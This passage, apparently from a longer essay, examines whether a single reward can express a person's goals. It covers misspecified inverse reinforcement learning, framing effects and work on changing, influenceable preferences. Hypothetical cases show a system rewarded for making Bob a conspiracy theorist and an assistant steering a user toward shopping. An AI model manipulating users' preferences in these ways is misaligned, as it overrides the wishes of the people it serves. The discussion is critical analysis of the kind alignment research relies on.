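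Suppose a woman drives to work by the motorway 99.89% of the time, by the coast road 0.1% and by the mountain road 0.01%. Under the maximum-entropy model, the coast road's return is log 10, or about 2.3, higher than the mountain road's. If the two small numbers are swapped in the records, no probability is wrong by more than a tenth of a percentage point, but the mountain road's estimated return is now 2.3 higher than the coast road's. The mistake has no visible effect while the motorway is open, but when it closes, a car that chooses routes by these estimated returns will take her over the mountain instead of along the coast.

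The discount can matter even more. Suppose a gardener is just willing to do one unit of work today for a flower that will bloom in a year. If her daily discount is 0.99, the flower will be worth 1/0.99³⁶⁵, or about 39 units, to her when it blooms. A robot that assumes a discount of 0.98 will infer about 1,594 units, 41 times too many. It will still make the right choice about flowers that take a year, because it plans with the same wrong discount. But if a new variety blooms in a week, the robot will be willing to do over 1,300 units of work today for a flower that is worth only about 37 to her today.

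Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because they don't average out, so more data only raises the probability the machine assigns to the wrong reward. In the earlier Bayesian example, each action changed the odds between two rewards by a factor of about 2.5. If a bias makes someone choose the worse action ten times in a row, the odds in favour of the wrong reward reach about 8,000 to 1.

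Better models of behaviour can reduce these errors, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* concludes that no realistic model will be free of them. The 2025 and 2026 results on shaping don't change this, because they assume the maximum-entropy model is correct.

### When there is no Markov reward to find

No Markov reward can express the goal of the owner of the two identical plants. Suppose she runs many experiments, feeding only the left plant in half of them and only the right plant in the other half. If the state records only which plant is in front of her, the robot sees that she feeds each plant half the time. The maximum-entropy model then gives feeding and not feeding the same reward.

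So the robot concludes that she doesn't care which plants get food, when she cares a great deal. If it copies her apparent indifference by tossing a coin at every visit, it will ruin nearly all her experiments. Observing her in a second environment won't reveal the mistake if she also feeds each plant half the time there, because equal rewards fit that behaviour too.

But the recordings contain evidence of her goal, since what she does at one plant predicts what she will do at the next. A program can check for such patterns before it infers a reward, and add the previous visit to the state if it finds them. This check would miss an owner who always happened to choose the left plant.

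## Does one person have the preferences the argument needs?

So far we have assumed that the principal has a ranking of histories, even if the ranking violates an axiom or the robot can't infer it from her behavior. The first premise of the argument for one principal requires this ranking to exist before anyone asks about it, and to stay the same however and whenever they ask. Well-known experiments suggest that people's preferences often don't meet these requirements.

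### Answers that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment in which 173 people chose between pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. Later, the participants saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of the 173, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

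These preferences are circular. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for as little as $3.50 and the long shot for no less than $5. She then values the long shot the same as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, values $3.50 the same as the safe bet, and prefers the safe bet to the long shot. The usual explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they set a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose.

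Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on how wording affects choices in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although both groups were offered the same two programmes.

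Each person read only one version, so nobody contradicted herself. But if the two groups were alike, at least about half of the participants would have answered differently had they read the other version. A preference relation ranks lotteries, not descriptions of them, so it can't include both answers. We could account for some of the Allais choices by treating winning nothing with and without regret as different outcomes. That doesn't work here, because the wording doesn't change who lives.

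People may have a settled ranking and sometimes misreport it, or they may work out a preference when someone asks for one, in which case the question affects the result. Both interpretations fit the data. The data come from questions about unfamiliar bets and imaginary epidemics, which few people have views about in advance, so we can't conclude that all preferences are formed this way. The plant owner would surely prefer a live plant to a dead one however the question was worded. But the first premise also requires her to rank lotteries over a vast number of month-long histories, most of which she has never thought about, and those rankings may well depend on the wording.

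### Is stating a goal different from pursuing it?

Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that people are irrational, and reply that expressing a goal is different from how one behaves in pursuing it. For example, a chess player who blunders still wants to win. They add that their theorem assumes people can express their goals rationally.

This is a good reply to evidence that people pursue their goals badly, but the participants in these two experiments were stating their preferences, which is about as direct an expression of a goal as an experimenter can get. If their answers misrepresented goals they already had, we need another way to find out what those goals were.

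Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't provide an account of goals separate from behaviour, because it infers them from what people do. Bowling and colleagues list demonstrations among the ways a designer can express her preferences. If a demonstration can depart from the goal behind it, the robot needs information about how they differ, which behaviour alone can't provide. Separating goals from behaviour therefore protects the first premise but weakens the fourth, that the machine can learn the reward by watching.

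Another possible source is what the person would choose after careful thought. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. A decision that someone has thought about for longer then counts as better evidence of what she wants. If the plant owner waters every Monday without checking the soil, a robot could infer that she does so to save trouble, not because she likes watering moist soil.

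Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that this assumption will exclude perverse explanations of behaviour, such as that she wants a dead plant and always fails to get it. The assumption is reasonable, but the designer still has to bring it to the data. It also helps only if careful thought leads to a single answer. Someone who reads both descriptions of the epidemic will see that they are equivalent, but she still has to choose a programme, and her choice may depend on which description she read first.

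So Bowling and colleagues' reply limits the reward hypothesis to goals that people can state consistently. It gives no reason to think that all of a person's goals can be stated consistently.

### Preferences built from values and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are never basic, because people prefer one option to another for reasons that involve values. They call a preference a thin concept because it only ranks two options. Values such as honesty, health and beauty are thick concepts, because they describe a thing as well as judge it.

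This matters when the options change. Suppose the plant owner would rather water her fern by hand than let a machine drip water into the pot. She might prefer this because she enjoys it or because she worries that the machine will leak. If someone invents a machine that can't leak, she should keep watering by hand if she enjoys it, but buy the machine if leaks were her only worry. A robot that has recorded only her preference, and not the reason for it, can't determine which choice is right for her.

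Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which a decision has three stages. A person first judges the options by each relevant value separately. She then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, in a way that may depend on context, and finally acts on the result. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may know which country is better for freedom and which for security, but still be unable to say which is better overall. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function represents them exactly.

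One could reply that values can be features in a reward function, each with a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this idea but think it makes values too simple. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made that easier. This shows only that the feature is hard to compute, and a reward function can include anything we can calculate from the history, however long that takes. The stronger objection is that a weighted sum always ranks the options, even when the person cannot.

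Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that rewards are suitable for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. Problems arise when a designer combines the rewards from several such tasks. Suppose an assistant earns up to 10 for a shopping session and up to 2 for a homework session, because different people chose the two scales. If the assistant maximizes the total, it should steer its user towards shopping, even though nobody judged shopping to be better than homework.

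They suggest that the assistant should instead have complete preferences only between histories with the same tasks at the same times, and no preference between histories whose tasks differ. It would then do each task as well as it could but have no preference about which task came next. As with the egg and the wedding album, no single utility function can represent these preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should follow the norms of its role, as a good human assistant would, instead of satisfying its user's preferences. A good assistant helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which country is better. It respects the values behind her requests, leaves her free to change them, and refuses to harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the training of language models already works partly this way. The people who rate responses usually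 answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, and they can give a high rating to a response they have no use for themselves.

Replacing preferences with norms raises several problems. Norms conflict too, and an assistant that must be both honest and kind has to decide what to do when it can't be both. If the norms rank every lottery over histories in a way that satisfies the axioms, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem a utility function still represents them, though it describes the assistant's role rather than the user. If the norms leave some lotteries unranked, the assistant may have no guidance in the cases where it most needs it.

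It is also unclear whose norms these are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide this collectively, which brings back the disagreements we avoided by assuming a single principal. The people who judge whether an assistant has behaved well may also be sensitive to wording, as the participants in the experiments were.

Finally, the assistant still has to find out what its user wants. Suppose the plant owner is moving abroad and decides to let her fern die. A robot that follows the norms of a good gardener would keep watering it, but a good assistant would confirm her decision and then stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a system must learn each user's preferences as well as how to help, so the difficulties of inferring preferences from behaviour remain.

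They call their paper a critical review and don't claim to prove any one thesis. Their points about incomplete preferences and separate tasks limit the reward hypothesis to contexts in which people are willing to trade one of their values against another. Their proposal about roles concerns what a system that serves someone ought to do, which is a different question from whether a reward can express what she wants.

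### When the person changes

Even someone with complete and consistent preferences may have different ones next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover such changes. The extended model has a separate reward function for each state of mind the person might be in, and the system's actions can affect her state of mind as well as the world.

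In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it does and returns to his natural state of mind if it doesn't. In each state of mind, Bob has a view about what the system should do at every step, including the steps when he is in the other state.

| | Reward according to natural Bob | Reward according to conspiracist Bob |
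|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system runs for five days and Bob starts in his natural state. We can score its behaviour in at least three ways.

| Whose reward counts | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start, for all five days | 50 | −500 |
| Each day's Bob, for that day | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end, for all five days | 50 | 500 |

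Under the second rule, natural Bob loses 100 on the first day, and conspiracist Bob then gains 100 on each of the other four. The system should therefore change his mind, even though he doesn't want it to. The third rule is even worse, because it ignores his original view and would favour changing his mind even if the system ran for only one day.

The second rule also adds up rewards from different versions of Bob, which assumes that their scales match. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the scale of each version's utilities. If we divide conspiracist Bob's numbers by 10, his choices between lotteries stay the same, but the score for always showing conspiracy theories falls from 300 to −60. The system then never gains by changing his mind, however long it runs. Whether changing Bob's mind pays off under this rule therefore depends on a choice of scale that neither version's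 preferences determine.

The first rule gives the answer most people would want here, but not in every case. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the rule requires the system to keep him one forever, and to pull him back if he ever changes his mind by chance. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under the first rule, the system should serve his original self by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

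Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including these three. One of the more cautious rules allows the system to act only if every possible version of the person considers the result at least as good as no action. Showing Bob nothing is the only option that passes this test, because his natural self objects to everything else. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either permits influence that people would probably reject or is so cautious that it often keeps the system from being useful. Their examples are very simple, but they are enough to show that a rule can fail.

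The paper's second example, which has exactly the same rewards, is meant to show that the right rule can't depend on the numbers alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and a system can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energetic she is glad of them and wants the system to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with energetic Diana but with natural Bob. Any rule that uses only the rewards and the effects of actions must treat the two cases alike.

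One possible objection is that a fuller description, such as one that included whether the system deceived Bob, would tell the cases apart. Carroll and colleagues agree that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. They also point out that adding Bob's state of mind to the state doesn't solve the problem. The reward can then depend on what he currently thinks, but someone still has to decide whether his current view is the one that counts. The obvious choice is to judge each day by the view Bob holds that day, which is the rule that favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

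None of this contradicts the reward hypothesis. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward can express that score. The state records everything that has happened, and the agent receives the entire score at the end. But the result applies only after someone has decided whose goal the score represents. Bob has two goals, so he doesn't fit the first premise of the argument for one principal, which is that one person has one goal.

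A defender of the premise can reply that Bob has only one ranking when he sets up the system. That ranking covers histories in which he later changes his mind, and he can rank those histories however he likes. He could want the system to follow his later views when they result from learning something true, and to disregard them when they result from manipulation. His ranking would still be a single preference relation over histories, but it would be very hard to state because he would have to define manipulation in advance.

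Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some changes in preference are neither improvements nor the result of manipulation. If a man stops ordering prawns because he learns he is allergic to them, a system can treat the new preference as a better-informed version of the old one. But someone who takes up a new way of life and comes to value different things hasn't corrected a mistake. Neither set of values is better informed, and the person's earlier self has no obvious right to decide between them.

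### Other languages for goals

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to the reward hypothesis less than their title suggests. They want researchers to abandon the other two dogmas entirely, which are focusing on environments instead of agents and treating learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a solution. They ask researchers only to treat the reward hypothesis with nuance and to be open to other languages for describing goals.

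Abel and colleagues add that preferences are only one such language. This affects the first premise more than the others, since the theorem of Bowling and colleagues starts from the assumption that every goal is a preference relation. The alternatives that Abel and colleagues mention are average reward, risk, constraints, logical goals and open-ended goals. The theorem already covers average reward, but literal constraints violate the independence axiom. An open-ended goal, such as to keep finding interesting things to do, may not give a definite ranking of histories until the agent has found some of those things. So *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* limits the hypothesis without denying it.

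### Organisms that only need to survive

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) draw on the study of evolution to respond to Abel and colleagues. They distinguish an organism's terminal goal, which is to survive long enough to reproduce, from its instrumental goals, such as staying at the right temperature and acidity. They say they aren't contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but argue that the terminal goal violates completeness and the instrumental goals violate independence.

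Completeness is a condition on the preferences of one agent. Their argument about it is that evolution produces many ways of living that nobody can rank. Grass, for example, isn't better or worse than grasshoppers, since each survives in its own niche. But evolution has no preferences, and no organism has to choose between these ways of living, so the example doesn't show that any agent's preferences are incomplete.

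Hamidi and Deacon also describe survival as a minimum standard that an organism either meets or fails, and infer that no scalar reward can represent it. This doesn't follow, because if all that matters is whether the organism meets the standard, we can give a utility of 1 to histories in which it does and 0 to the rest. The resulting ranking is complete, with many ties. To show that completeness fails, they would need a preferential gap like the one between the egg and the album.

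The argument about independence is stronger. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having several needs doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis. They object that a need is a limit to respect rather than a quantity to maximize. Suppose an animal finds 10 units of food a day in the open, with a 4% risk of death, or 4 units under cover, with no risk. If it must keep its average risk at 2% or less, it gets the most food by foraging in the open half the time, for an average of 7 units a day. As in Szepesvári's example, no single reward makes this mixture the only optimal policy.

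But an animal doesn't necessarily have a goal of this kind just because some conditions would kill it. A lethal body temperature is a limit within each life, not on an average over possible lives. A utility function can represent this limit by giving low values to histories that end early. Independence fails only if the animal has a fixed allowance of risk and doesn't care how much of it is used.

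Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal, and that in complex, changing environments, artificial agents with several competing "selves" can do better than agents with one reward. These findings concern how brains and programs learn, so they don't settle whether a single reward could express the goal. Hamidi and Deacon mostly discuss where goals come from, which the reward hypothesis leaves open, rather than what a reward can express.

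### People who set their own goals

Some psychologists ask where a person's rewards come from, since no designer supplies them as in standard reinforcement learning. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed in 2019 that people and other animals compare their present condition with a desired one, and value whatever brings the two closer together. In 2023 Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argued that theories of learning should explain how people choose their goals, because a goal affects what people attend to, which actions they consider and what counts as a reward. For example, a wrong note is a failure for a pianist practising a piece, but it may be a success for one looking for a new tune.

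On these accounts, the reward is derived from the goal. Suppose a woman's body holds 6 units of water and she needs 10, and the reward for a drink is how much closer it brings her to 10. A drink of 3 units takes her to 9, which reduces the distance from 4 to 1, so its reward is 3. A second drink of 3 units takes her to 12, which increases the distance from 1 to 2, so its reward is −1. The same drink has two different rewards, but the reward is Markov if the state includes how much water she has.

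The reward hypothesis requires that some reward match the goal, but the reward doesn't have to exist before the goal or cause it. As long as the woman's target stays fixed, her case supports the hypothesis. Juechems and Summerfield therefore address how an animal comes to have a goal, which is a different question from whether a reward can express one.

The position is less clear when people choose new targets. Suppose the plant owner gets bored with ferns and decides to breed orchids. If she chose orchids because she expected to enjoy them more, both goals serve a longer-term preference, and we can look for a reward that expresses it. But she may have had no preference about orchids until she committed herself to growing them, so that there was nothing earlier for a robot to infer or a reward to express. In that case, the work of Molinaro and Collins suggests a limit on the first premise,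 since some goals don't exist until a person adopts them. The reward hypothesis could still be true of each goal once she has it, but a reward inferred from her years of growing ferns would not have led a robot to buy an orchid.
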